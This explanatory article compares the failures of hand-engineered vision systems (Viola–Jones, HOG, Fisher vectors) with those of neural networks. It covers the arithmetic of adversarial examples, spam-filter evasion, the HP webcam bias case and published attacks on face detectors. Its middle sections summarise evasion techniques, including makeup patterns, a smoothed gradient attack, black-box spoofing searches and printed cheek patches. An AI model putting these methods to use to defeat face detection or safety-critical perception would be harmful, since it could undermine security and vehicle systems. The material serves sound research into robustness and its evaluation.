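# Hand-engineered and learned machine vision: how each fails, and whether legible features help

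## Hand-engineered vision, learned vision and how to compare their failures

Machine vision, or computer vision, is the use of computers to get information from images, such as whether a photograph contains a face, which way a camera is moving, or where the edge of a road lies. For decades, vision systems relied on hand-engineered features, which are measurements of an image whose formulas a person wrote. One example is the difference in brightness between two neighbouring rectangles. During the 2010s, neural networks, which learn their own measurements from example images, took over much of this work.

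Hand-engineered and learned vision systems both make mistakes, and people have learned to provoke mistakes in both. A well-known example is that a change too faint for anyone to see can lead a neural network to label a panda a gibbon. Because the failures of hand-engineered systems are less well known, people can still hope that a feature they can read and reason about is also one they can trust, for instance in a car or an aircraft, where a perception error can kill. Testing that hope requires working out what the two kinds of system share and which of their failures can be compared.

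### Two pipelines

A classical system first uses a fixed formula to turn the image, which is a grid of brightness numbers, into a descriptor, a shorter or more useful list of numbers. Well-known formulas include the rectangle differences of the Viola–Jones face detector, HOG (histograms of oriented gradients, which tally edge directions in small cells) and SIFT (which describes the surroundings of distinctive points so that software can find them again in another picture). A later stage turns the descriptor into an answer. For recognition, this stage is a classifier, a rule that assigns a label such as "pedestrian". For measurement, it is often a geometric solver, which can use the equations of perspective to calculate the camera's movement from the positions of the same points in two successive frames.

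A learned network takes in the pixels directly. The usual kind for images, a convolutional network, slides small grids of weights across the picture, multiplies and adds at each position, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this through many layers. Training sets all the weights by running labelled images through the network, computing how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. The network therefore learns its features and its final decision rule together.

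Hand-engineered and learned vision differ in degree, because few classical systems were entirely hand-made. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) describes a strong classical system. The system doubles the image's size, computes SIFT descriptors every three pixels at seven scales and takes the square roots of their values. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, then cuts each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80. A statistical model of typical descriptors serves as a vocabulary, and the Fisher vector, a list of 40,960 numbers, records how the image departs from it. The classifier takes this vector as input. A person wrote the SIFT formula, but the compression, the vocabulary and the classifier's weights were learned from data.

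Hand-engineered and learned systems could even share the same last stage. *Efficient On-the-fly Category Retrieval using ConvNets and GPUs* (2014) used a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, with weights chosen to keep the training classes well apart. Its input was Fisher vectors in one version and the output of a network with its final layer removed in another. The switch to deep networks also took time. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), an account of the annual contest in labelling photographs, calls 2012 the turning point, but that year's runner-up in classification still used Fisher vectors and linear classifiers. By 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep networks.

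The remaining difference between hand-engineered and learned vision is mostly legibility. A component is legible if a person can state what it computes and reason about it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, observed that a single feature in a traditional system, such as a colour histogram, is often easy to interpret. In the networks they examined, random mixtures of internal units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves, which undercut the practice of interpreting units one by one. But legible components don't necessarily make the whole system legible. Anyone can learn what SIFT measures, but this helps very little in predicting what 40,960 fitted weights on top of it will do with an unusual picture.

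### Natural failures and attacks

A natural failure is an error on ordinary input that nobody designed to cause it, such as an image with fog, an odd camera angle or a shadow shaped like a person. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the system gets it wrong but a person would still judge it correctly. The definition has changed little since Szegedy and colleagues coined the term. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

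The perturbation budget sets a numerical limit on what counts as a "small" change. A common budget lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Others limit the average size of the change across the whole image. An adversarial patch, by contrast, is a printed or pasted pattern that covers only a small part of the scene but can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes.

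An attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much as their budget. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the system's internals, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about them and may only be able to submit inputs and watch the outputs. In a direct attack, the attacker computes the change against the same system the attack is tested on. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes it against another system, usually a stand-in trained for the purpose, and hopes it also works on the target.

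### Why many small changes add up

The basic mechanism needs no neural network. Take a classifier that computes a score w·x, meaning that it multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the products, and that answers "yes" when the score is positive. Let the attacker change every input by at most e. The best plan is to raise each input whose weight is positive by e, and to lower each input whose weight is negative by e. Every input then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

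e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No other change within the budget moves the score further.

The researcher Andrej Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, worked this through with ten numbers:

- input x = (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1)
- weights w = (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1)

The products sum to −3, which the classifier converts into a 5% probability of "yes". The absolute values of the weights sum to 10, so if e is 0.5, the score can rise by 5, from −3 to 2, which raises the probability to 88%.

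A change of 0.5 is not tiny beside inputs of 1 to 5, but images can need a much smaller change because they have so many inputs. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, and if the weights stayed the same size, changing each number by only 0.0004 would produce a shift of 5. Real weights tend to be smaller when there are more of them, so the change needed is usually larger than this. The comparison with random noise still holds. Random changes mostly cancel, and for equal-sized weights their typical effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs, whereas the effect of a coordinated change grows with the number itself. At 12,288 inputs, a coordinated change has about 111 times the effect of random changes of the same size. This is why a system can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail when a faint, deliberate pattern is added.

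Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered images to fool a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, which is enough for a person to see. They justified this limit by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read the altered ones easily. At the same limit, a linear classifier for all ten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong.

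The "fast gradient sign method" attacks a network by using the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient measures how fast the training error rises as each pixel brightens. Close to any given image, a network behaves roughly like a linear score with the gradient as its weights, so the method moves each pixel by e in the direction of the gradient's sign. On photographs, a change of about one brightness level could be enough to cause an error.

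Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear is not a full explanation. The theory requires an image and its altered copy to lie on the same straight stretch of the network's function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the function bent more often along the attack direction than along random ones. The theory's arithmetic is therefore only a useful approximation for a network, though it is exact for a linear classifier. Anyone who goes back to linear classifiers to escape the problem is choosing the models to which the theory applies most exactly.

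Szegedy and colleagues had already compared the two on handwritten digits. They measured the average change per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, at which a model misclassified all its training images.

| Model tested by Szegedy and colleagues | Error on unaltered test digits | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak limit on weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger limit | 9.4% | 0.10 |
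| Linear, extreme limit | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The best linear classifier and the networks failed at nearly the same size of change to the image. The linear classifiers that withstood larger changes were less accurate on unaltered images.

All of these models read raw pixels. In a classical pipeline the linear score applies to the descriptor, so the sum of weights limits how much a change in the descriptor can alter the score, and the attacker still has to find pixel changes that produce that change. A well-designed feature might therefore help. Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, offer some evidence that the choice of inputs matters. They altered images of 3s and 8s by small random steps, keeping each step that moved the score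 towards the wrong answer. With all 784 pixels as input, a linear SVM misclassified the image after a median of 903 steps, a nonlinear SVM after 1,699 and a network after 1,911. When they kept only the 17 most informative pixels, error rates under attack fell substantially for all three, and the linear classifier resisted strong attacks better than the others. With fewer inputs, an attacker has fewer small changes to add together. However, results from 17 pixels of a clean digit may not carry over to a street scene, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, treat the security of the features as a separate requirement from the security of the classifier that uses them.

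### Attacks before deep learning

The first targets were spam filters. A typical filter of the early 2000s scored an email by adding up weights for the words in it, the same linear score as before but with word counts in place of pixels. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a message past the filter while leaving it readable. Because the score is a sum, a spammer can misspell the words that count most heavily against the message and add words that count in its favour.

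In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their text inside images, where word-based filters could not detect it. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and the spammers added noise patterns to defeat that software. These were real attacks on machine vision from before deep learning, carried out by people with money at stake.

Methods for attacking more complicated classifiers came later. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), earlier work had covered linear classifiers and one wider family, but not neural networks or most nonlinear SVMs. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (first published in 2013; online version dated 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues successfully attacked both neural networks and nonlinear SVMs. Their program altered a malicious PDF file step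 by step, following the gradient of the classifier's score, until the file looked legitimate. The attack also worked when the attacker had only a stand-in for the real classifier.

Szegedy and colleagues reached much the same technique that year while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected visible changes to the object or its background, but found almost none. This surprising result drew in a large new community, and many of its papers date the subject from 2014. Biggio and Roli say that date is wrong. They have a stake in the question because they co-authored the PDF attack, but NIST's history agrees with them on the spam filters and credits both groups with independent discovery in 2013. A reader who starts in 2014 will think adversarial examples are a defect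 of deep networks, when the first systems fooled were linear classifiers using features that people had picked.

### Three questions, and some traps in the answers

We can compare systems that otherwise have little in common by asking the same three questions about every failure: how large a change broke the system, whether its designers could have foreseen the failure, and what it took to fix the system.

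Researchers usually measure the size of a failure under attack by the smallest change that causes an error, or by the error rate when changes are held to a fixed limit. Biggio and Roli prefer to plot the error rate as that limit rises, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. Natural failures have no such limit, so their size means how far conditions had strayed from those the designers planned for.

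Legible features should help designers predict failures. The designer of a linear classifier, for example, can work out the largest possible shift in its score before anyone attacks it, using only addition. It is less clear how often designers do this calculation, and a failure that is easy to explain afterwards was not necessarily easy to predict.

Repair means any change that removes a known failure, such as new code, new training data, a new feature or a limit on use. A network may be easier to repair than a legible part, even though the legible part can be easier to diagnose. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained their network on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, and its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was 81.4%. They pointed out that a linear classifier benefits less from such training, because it cannot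 hold its score steady around each training example and still give different examples different answers.

Comparisons go wrong most easily when the two systems differ in accuracy to begin with. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs by the same procedure that had produced the ImageNet test images, with no attacker involved. Accuracy fell for the old method and the new one alike:

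| System tested by Recht and colleagues | Original images | New images | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 31% | 17% |
| Best network on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 13% | 63% |

Counted in points, the two are level. As a share of correct answers lost, the classical system did far worse, and by the growth in errors the network did. All three descriptions are accurate, so a claim that one system "degrades more" means nothing until its author names the measure. (The Fisher vector figures also come from the researchers' own version, which scored well below published results for the method.)

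Unequal effort by attackers is harder to correct for. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files around a nonlinear SVM. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past it, which they credited to the classifier's nonlinearity. But Biggio and Roli explain that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and when Šrndić and Laskov later tried the gradient method, detectors of this kind proved vulnerable. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Attack programs also differ in quality, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed tests can make robustness guarantees invalid. Networks have had most of the attention for a decade, and many hand-engineered features contain steps, such as sorting edges into bins, that give a standard gradient attack little to follow. A classical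 system with no published attack may therefore be robust, or nobody may have tried very hard to attack it.

Probably the most common mistake is to treat a transferred attack as if it were a direct one. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) show in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that, for small changes of fixed overall size, the harm done by a transferred attack is roughly the harm done by a direct one multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two systems' gradients. A cosine never exceeds 1, so under this approximation a transferred attack does at most as much harm as a direct one, and surviving a transferred attack puts no upper limit on the harm a direct one could do. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with digits, images altered to fool the weakly limited linear classifier fooled it every time, but fooled the 100-unit network only 2% of the time. Direct attacks made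 that network misclassify every digit, with a slightly smaller average change to the images.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) encountered several of these difficulties in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*. They altered small photographs to defeat a network, VGG16, and then gave the same images to classifiers that used HOG descriptors. VGG16's accuracy fell from 98% to about 18%, while the best HOG classifier's fell from 86.2% to 59.8%. These results don't show that HOG is more robust, because only VGG16 was attacked directly. Hsain and colleagues also make a fairer comparison, with a second network that received transferred images, and its accuracy fell only from 90% to about 77%. They conclude that HOG offers no inherent defence. Their evidence supports this for transferred attacks but doesn't show how much worse a direct attack would be. The starting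 accuracies are also doubtful. They seem to have been measured on images the classifiers had trained on, since the four classical classifiers scored between 23% and 41% on held-out images.

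## Face detection: Viola–Jones and the networks that replaced it

Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face, and where. Face recognition then works out whose face it is. It can only use faces that a detector has found, so anyone who avoids detection also avoids recognition. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes the best-known hand-engineered detector. The detector could process 15 small video frames a second on an ordinary desktop computer, about 15 times as fast as any earlier system, and it became the industry standard. Several people then tried to defeat it with quite different methods, and it also seems to have caused a very public natural failure. Others have since attacked the networks that replaced it.

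### How the detector works

The Viola–Jones detector moves a square window across the picture, 24 by 24 pixels at its smallest, then repeats the pass with larger windows. At each position it classifies the window as face or not face. It does this using features that measure differences in brightness. Most subtract the sum of the pixel values in one rectangle from the sum in a neighbouring rectangle of the same size, though some use three or four rectangles. To make this quick, the software first builds a table in which each entry holds the sum of all the pixel values above and to the left of that point. The sum for a rectangle of any size then takes only four lookups.

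A 24 by 24 window has 576 pixels but about 160,000 possible rectangle features, and a learning procedure called AdaBoost chooses among them. In each round it tries every feature with every useful threshold and keeps the pair that best separates faces from non-faces in the training set. Such a pair is a weak classifier, a yes-or-no test that may be only slightly better than guessing. Before each new round, AdaBoost gives more weight to the examples the last test got wrong. The tests it picked early were wrong 10% to 30% of the time, and the later ones 40% to 50%.

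The detector then takes a weighted sum of the chosen tests' yes-or-no answers, as a linear classifier does with pixels. A test with error rate ε gets weight log((1 − ε)/ε), so one that is wrong 10% of the time counts more than five times as much as one that is wrong 40% of the time.

A person wrote the formula for the features, and AdaBoost used training data to select among them. The first two it selected are still easy to understand. The first compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, because the eye region is usually darker. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

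A single vote among 200 features found 95% of faces, but it raised a false alarm in one of every 14,084 windows. Viola and Jones wanted a rate closer to one in a million, and adding more features to the vote would have made an already slow program slower. They instead used a cascade of 38 separate votes, or stages, with 6,060 features in all. The first stage uses only the two features just described. It rejects about half of all non-faces and lets nearly every face through. The second uses ten features and rejects 80% of non-faces. The detector permanently discards any window that a stage rejects. It discards most windows in the early stages, so it measures an average of eight features per window.

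The pass rates of the stages multiply, so ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces will together pass about 90% of faces and six non-faces in a million. To keep 90% of faces through 38 stages, each stage has to pass about 99.7% of them. Viola and Jones therefore lowered each stage's threshold until it missed almost no faces in a validation set, and accepted more false alarms from that stage. Most learning algorithms try to make few errors overall rather than to miss few faces, as Viola and Jones noted in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*.

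In a test on 130 photographs containing 507 faces, the finished detector scanned about 75 million windows, found 91.4% of the faces and raised 50 false alarms.

### Hiding a face

The stage thresholds were set for ordinary faces, and the cascade cannot recover a face that any stage wrongly rejects. Someone trying to hide a real face therefore only has to make it fail the easiest stage, while a false face must pass all 38 to be accepted. The first stage depends on two comparisons, both involving the eyes.

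The detector tolerates small shifts, so it normally finds the same face in several overlapping windows of slightly different sizes. A disguise has to make it reject every one of these windows, though not necessarily at the same stage.

Viola and Jones had already more or less described how the disguise would work. They reported that their detector usually failed when the eyes were covered, but usually still found a face when the mouth was covered. It also became unreliable when a head tilted sideways by more than about 15 degrees or turned by more than about 45.

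In *CV Dazzle*, a 2010 master's project at New York University, Harvey applied this kind of knowledge to makeup and hairstyles. Harvey calls the result the first documented camouflage to work against a computer vision algorithm, although spammers had been hiding text from image-reading software some years earlier. The designs were based partly on the features and partly on a search with a genetic algorithm, which varies a set of candidates and keeps the best over many generations. The search produced the pictures that the detector scored as most face-like, and these showed how heavily the detector relied on dark eye sockets, a steady nose bridge, shadow under the nose and symmetry. Harvey then reversed the pattern, with light colours on dark skin, dark colours on light skin, and hair across the bridge of the nose.

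Harvey tested photographs of five such looks against four trained versions of the detector that come with OpenCV, a free library of vision software. Three of the versions detect faces from the front and one detects faces in profile. The looks blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations, but the profile version still detected a face in the first look. The photographs were posed and lit like passport photographs, and Harvey warns that overhead light moves the shadows and changes the outcome. Anyone in the street would notice the looks, though they would still see a face.

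Harvey's later project, *HyperFace*, took the opposite approach. It is a printed textile, first shown at the end of 2016, that carries dozens of crude face-like patterns. Software often keeps only the largest face in view or the one detected with the most confidence, so a decoy near the wearer's head can draw the detection away from the real face. For the demonstration, Harvey set the minimum face size to 24 pixels, the lowest possible, because the printed faces were small. A system set to ignore small faces might not have detected them. Harvey says that the cloth does not make anyone invisible and that its value as camouflage "has now passed".

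Both projects depended on many systems using the same few trained versions of Viola–Jones, so whatever beat one system beat them all. They stopped being useful when the industry replaced Viola–Jones. Harvey dates that change in security systems to between 2013 and 2016, which may be a little early, because researchers still called Viola–Jones by far the dominant detector in 2016.

### How small a change was enough

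Makeup can make the Viola–Jones detector fail, but it doesn't show how small a change is enough. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) measured this with a white-box attack on the detector itself. The standard gradient method doesn't work on this detector because each weak classifier compares a feature with a threshold and jumps from one output to another. Away from the threshold, a small change to a pixel doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image.

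To get round this, they replaced each jump with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the same threshold. The test "is f greater than b?", where f is the feature's value and b the threshold, became sig(k × (f − b)). A large k makes the curve almost as steep as the original jump, and a small k gives a gentler slope that is easier to follow. Their program tried different values of k as it looked for the smallest change to the face that would pull the first stage's total below its passing mark. They then tested the altered picture on the real detector, which still had its jumps.

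The attack worked on 19 of 20 photographs of public figures. The mean change to a pixel on the face was 16.06, which Sharif and colleagues called relatively high and noticeable. That figure adds together the changes in red, green and blue, so it comes to a little over 5 levels per colour, assuming the usual scale of 0 to 255. Attacks on networks are commonly limited to 8 levels. The comparison is loose, because 8 is the maximum for every pixel, while 5 is an average that some pixels must have exceeded, perhaps by a lot. Even so, the result suggests that the detector can be broken without gross changes to the image.

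In a second version, Sharif and colleagues first added accessories to the pictures, including glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses and a winter hat, chosen for their colour and contrast. All 20 faces then evaded detection, and the mean pixel change fell to 3.01. This figure makes the attack look somewhat subtler than it was, because it excludes the changes made by the accessories. They worked only with digital images and left physical tests of the detector attack for later.

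The sigmoid trick matters beyond this detector because many hand-engineered features contain similar jumps. Here, the attackers needed only about one equation to get around them.

### Making a face out of nothing

The opposite attack, in which the detector finds a face that people do not see, should be harder because the picture has to pass every stage. McCoyd and Wagner (2016) managed it in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* without using any knowledge of the features. Their programs submitted pictures to OpenCV's implementation of the detector, and the only feedback was whether it had found a face.

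They first blended a photograph of a face with a cover picture, hoping that people would stop seeing the face before the detector stopped finding it, but the detector failed first every time.

| Cover picture in McCoyd and Wagner's test | Most cover at which Viola–Jones still found the face | Least cover at which people began to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 16% | 58% |
| Sand | 8% | 74% |
| Plain grey | 45% | 95% |

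McCoyd and Wagner were the only human judges, but the gaps between human and detector performance are too wide for that to matter much. The table is also a rare measurement of how badly the detector handles ordinary degradation. The detector missed a face in a blend with just over 8% sand, though a person could still make out that face at 70%.

A guided random search succeeded. The program picked a pixel at random, moved its value halfway towards that of the cover picture, and ran the detector again. It kept the change if the detector still found the face and undid it otherwise. After thousands of steps, the picture no longer stood out as a face to McCoyd and Wagner, but the detector still found one. This worked on digital files with granite, sand or plain white as the cover, but failed when they showed the pictures on a tablet and photographed them with a webcam.

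To fix this, they measured how the screen and camera changed a picture, including the blur, the noise, the brighter centre and the loss of contrast in dark areas, and wrote software to simulate these effects. The search now kept a change only if the detector found the face in all ten simulated photographs. Accepting two out of three let too many lucky results through, and the search moved towards pictures that rarely worked. With a white cover, after 22,614 steps, the result looked like abstract dots, and the detector found a face in it 97% of the time through the real webcam. About 4,000 steps later, the rate had dropped to 70%.

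The improved method failed on granite. The face remained recognisable to people until about 9,000 steps, but the detection rate through the camera had already fallen to zero by 6,000. The successful pictures were also shown to a fixed webcam inside a low-glare box, conditions very different from those in a corridor with a security guard.

### The HP webcam

A video posted to YouTube on 10 December 2009 shows two colleagues, Desi and Wanda, trying out a Hewlett-Packard computer whose camera was supposed to follow the user's face. The camera followed Wanda, who is white, but when Desi, who is Black, moved into the frame, it returned to its normal position and stayed there. HP replied on 21 December, according to *HP Investigating Alleged Racist Facial-Tracking Software* (Ferguson, 2009). Computerworld gives the reply's title as "Customer Feedback is Important to Us".

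HP said its face-tracking software used "standard algorithms" that measured contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and that it believed the camera might have trouble when too little light fell on the person from the front (The Register, 2009). A copy of the statement in a Neowin forum thread, *Face Tracking HP Webcams Can't Track Black Faces*, matches this explanation word for word. HP did not name Viola–Jones, but Viola and Jones describe their first two features in almost the same terms, so the software was very probably their detector or one closely related to it.

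The light and Desi's skin probably both contributed, and the detector's arithmetic shows how they could combine. To cancel differences in lighting, Viola and Jones divided every feature by the standard deviation of the brightness in the window, a measure of how much its pixels vary. Imagine a window split evenly between eyes at brightness 40 and cheeks at 60. The difference is 20 and the standard deviation is 10, so the result is 2. If the face reflects half as much light, the brightness values become 20 and 30. The difference and the standard deviation both halve, so the result is still 2 and the darker face is not yet at a disadvantage.

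If a bright wall behind the person, at brightness 240, fills a tenth of the window, the standard deviation for the lighter face rises to about 58 and the result drops from 2 to 0.35. For the darker face, the result drops to about 0.15. Real faces are more complicated than two blocks of grey, but the example shows how a correction that gives both faces the same result in even light can give them different results against a bright background.

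Tests at the time fit this. According to Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009), *Consumer Reports* found that the camera needed light from the front and that people with darker skin seemed to have to sit closer. TIME's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* reports that two Sony cameras also tended to ignore people with dark complexions. It attributes such failures partly to the software shrinking images before analysing them to save computing time, which discards detail that a person watching the video can still see.

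HP's designers or their suppliers could have known about the risk, because Viola and Jones had reported five years earlier that their detector sometimes failed when harsh backlighting left a face very dark against a light background. Detection improved when they left extreme pixels out of the calculation, so that the bright background no longer overwhelmed the face. They judged this fix too slow, because it didn't work with the lookup table that made the rest of the detector fast.

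Viola and Jones described their detector's weakness on backlit faces as a lighting problem and gave no results by skin tone, so a reader in 2004 would not necessarily have seen who would be most affected. Their 4,916 training faces came from a random crawl of the web.

HP would not tell TIME how it had tested the webcam. It said it was working on the problem with its partners, and in the meantime it gave customers advice on lighting and instructions for adjusting the camera's backlight setting. In effect, the people the camera had failed had to limit how they used it.

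### Attacks on the networks

Learned detectors were more accurate, but some kept the cascade. MTCNN, a popular one, runs three small networks in turn. The first proposes regions that may contain a face, the second narrows them down, and the third makes the final decision and locates features such as the eyes. Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, guessed that nobody had published an attack on MTCNN because the cascade made it robust. Since standard methods were hard to apply to all three networks together, they attacked only the first. A face that it misses never reaches the other two.

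Like Viola–Jones, a face detector with learned features can be defeated by patterns worn on the face. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues printed black-and-white adversarial patches on an ordinary printer and attached them to a person's cheeks or to a medical mask. They computed the pattern from many pictures of the person, varying in head position, size and brightness, so that it would not depend on a single view. The patches defeated detection in real video but worked poorly on people who weren't in the pictures used to make them. This makes them closer to Harvey's individually tailored looks than to a disguise anyone could wear.

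In *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a more general attack, meant to defeat detectors whose workings they did not know. For each of three public networks, including MTCNN, they computed a heat map of the image areas that contributed most to its decision. They combined the maps and adjusted a printed pattern until the hot areas moved off the face. The resulting patches, one for each cheek, measured 5 by 6 centimetres and left the eyes, nose and mouth uncovered.

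Ma and colleagues then used them for a transferred attack on other systems. The patches hid faces from the camera apps of four phones and a laptop, from a payment app and from a commercial surveillance camera. Patches with random patterns hid nobody, so covering the cheeks was not enough by itself. In a controlled comparison, 97.5% of pictures taken at 60 centimetres evaded detection. On video the patches weakened with distance:

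| Video made by Ma and colleagues | Frames | Frames in which the detector found the face |
|---|---|---|
| No patches, 30 to 90 cm | 647 | 647 |
| Patches, 30 cm | 575 | 3 |
| Patches, 60 cm | 645 | 11 |
| Patches, 90 cm | 352 | 19 |

Even at 90 centimetres, the detection rate is about 5%. But surveillance cameras are often several metres away, and Ma and colleagues concede that long distances, poor light or blur could make the patches useless. Narrower patches of 3 or 4 centimetres were much less effective, and two of six newer networks were somewhat resistant to the patches in good light.

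The changes needed to fool Viola–Jones and the later networks are fairly similar in size. Harvey's looks and Ma and colleagues' patches both cover a good part of the face with high-contrast shapes that any passer-by would notice, but they have to go in different places. Harvey had to disturb the eyes and nose bridge, as anyone who knew the features Viola–Jones uses would expect. The patches work on the cheeks, leaving visible every feature a person would use to find a face, and it's hard to see how a designer could have predicted that by thinking about faces.

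Networks also do worse in poor light. Ma and colleagues generally got lower confidence scores in near-darkness than in ordinary light, whether or not the tester wore patches, and one network, UltraFace, could not find faces in the dark at all. They tested the effect of light and distance, not skin tone, so their results don't show whether switching to learned detectors closed the gap that Desi's video exposed. Finding out would require counting missed faces for people of different skin tones under the same lighting.

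### Whom the legible features helped

Attackers did use the features. Harvey's style advice, such as hiding the nose bridge, reads like a list of what the detector measures, and Sharif and colleagues needed its exact thresholds. But having a copy of the detector seems to have helped attackers more than understanding it. Harvey ran a search as well as reasoning about features. McCoyd and Wagner used only the detector's yes-or-no answers. They also tried estimating which parts of the picture the detector was most sensitive to and changing the other parts most. This hid the face less well than random changes did, because it left the key features intact and people recognised the face at once.

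OpenCV included a free copy of Viola–Jones, so anyone could test a disguise against it as often as they liked. They could do the same with the public networks that Ma and colleagues used. An attacker who can run a detector a hundred thousand times doesn't have to know what it measures to fool it.

The detector's legible features made good explanations possible. HP could say in a sentence what its software compared and why dim light would make it fail, which no maker of a learned detector could do so easily, but it said this only after the video. Viola and Jones did not derive their list of failures from the features. They write that they noticed the failures by watching the detector run on test images, as one would with a neural network. The features helped explain the failures afterwards, and a careful reader could have used them to predict both CV Dazzle and the HP complaints, but there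 is little sign that anyone did so in time.

The detector was also hard to repair. One natural defence is to have several detectors vote, which Viola and Jones tried as a way to improve accuracy. They trained three versions from different starting examples and required two to agree. With 10 false alarms allowed, the share of faces found rose from 76.1% to 81.1%, but with 95 allowed it rose only from 92.9% to 93.2%. They attributed the modest gain to the three versions' tendency to make the same mistakes. Voting would probably have helped even less against a deliberate disguise, because each of Harvey's looks beat all three frontal versions at once.

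CV Dazzle's first designs finally stopped working when neural networks replaced Viola–Jones. Harvey argues that this change also removed the single point of failure, since networks, unlike the old OpenCV files, differ from one system to another. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that networks are still similar enough for one pattern to fool several of them. At 60 centimetres, patches made with two networks did 40% better than patches made with one, and adding a third network gave another 12%. The patches made with three networks also worked on commercial products whose internal workings the researchers had never examined.

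A network's owner can retrain it on pictures of people wearing the patches. Ma and colleagues recommend this, along with slightly degrading images before detection and using software to find and repaint suspicious areas, but they did not test any of these defences. Viola–Jones could also have been retrained this way, because its stages were learned from training data. The first full training run took weeks, but a later version of the program needed about a day. Sharif and colleagues hoped for something closer to legible features, in the form of systems that classify faces by attributes a person would recognise instead of by pixel brightness, but they stated this as a belief and did not test it.

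The only defence shown to work against the cheek patches was a different sensor. The patches defeated the three phones, out of four, that relied on an ordinary camera for face unlocking. They failed against the iPhone, which projects infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape in three dimensions. A designer could have predicted this, because ink changes how bright a cheek looks but not its shape.

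## HOG object detectors: false alarms and adversarial noise

The Viola–Jones detector works because nearly all faces share a pattern of light and dark. Pedestrians, cars and chairs share no such pattern. A coat may be lighter or darker than the street behind it, so a program that looks for people must rely mostly on outlines. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) is a descriptor that records outlines. Dalal and Triggs introduced it in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), and it became a standard part of programs that find everyday objects in photographs.

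Some researchers turned HOG descriptors back into pictures to find out why detectors raised false alarms. Others measured how much faint noise designed to fool a neural network disrupted classifiers that use HOG. The step in HOG that corrects for uneven light probably matters for both problems.

### How HOG describes a picture

HOG starts by measuring edges. At each pixel, it subtracts the brightness of the left-hand neighbour from that of the right-hand one, and the brightness of the pixel above from that of the pixel below. If the two differences are 40 and 30, the edge has a strength of 50, by Pythagoras's theorem, and a direction of about 37 degrees.

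The software then divides the picture into cells, often 8 by 8 pixels, and totals the edge strength in each cell by direction. The original version uses nine bins of 20 degrees each, covering 0 to 180 degrees. Each pixel splits its edge strength between the two nearest bins. In the example, the bin centred on 30 degrees gets about 33 and the bin centred on 50 degrees gets about 17. Each pixel also shares its contribution among the nearest cells. The result records how much edge a cell contains in each direction, but not where in the cell the edges lie.

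The last step is contrast normalisation. The software groups neighbouring cells into overlapping blocks, for instance 2 by 2 cells, and divides every number in a block by the square root of the sum of the block's squared numbers. If the light on a scene halves, the differences and the divisor both halve, so the descriptor stays the same. Some versions also reduce any value above 0.2 to 0.2, to limit the influence of a single strong edge.

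Dalal and Triggs tested each stage of their detector separately. It worked best when it measured edges and their directions finely, used fairly coarse cells, and normalised carefully in overlapping blocks. It separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing pedestrian test, so they collected a harder one with more than 1,800 labelled images of people.

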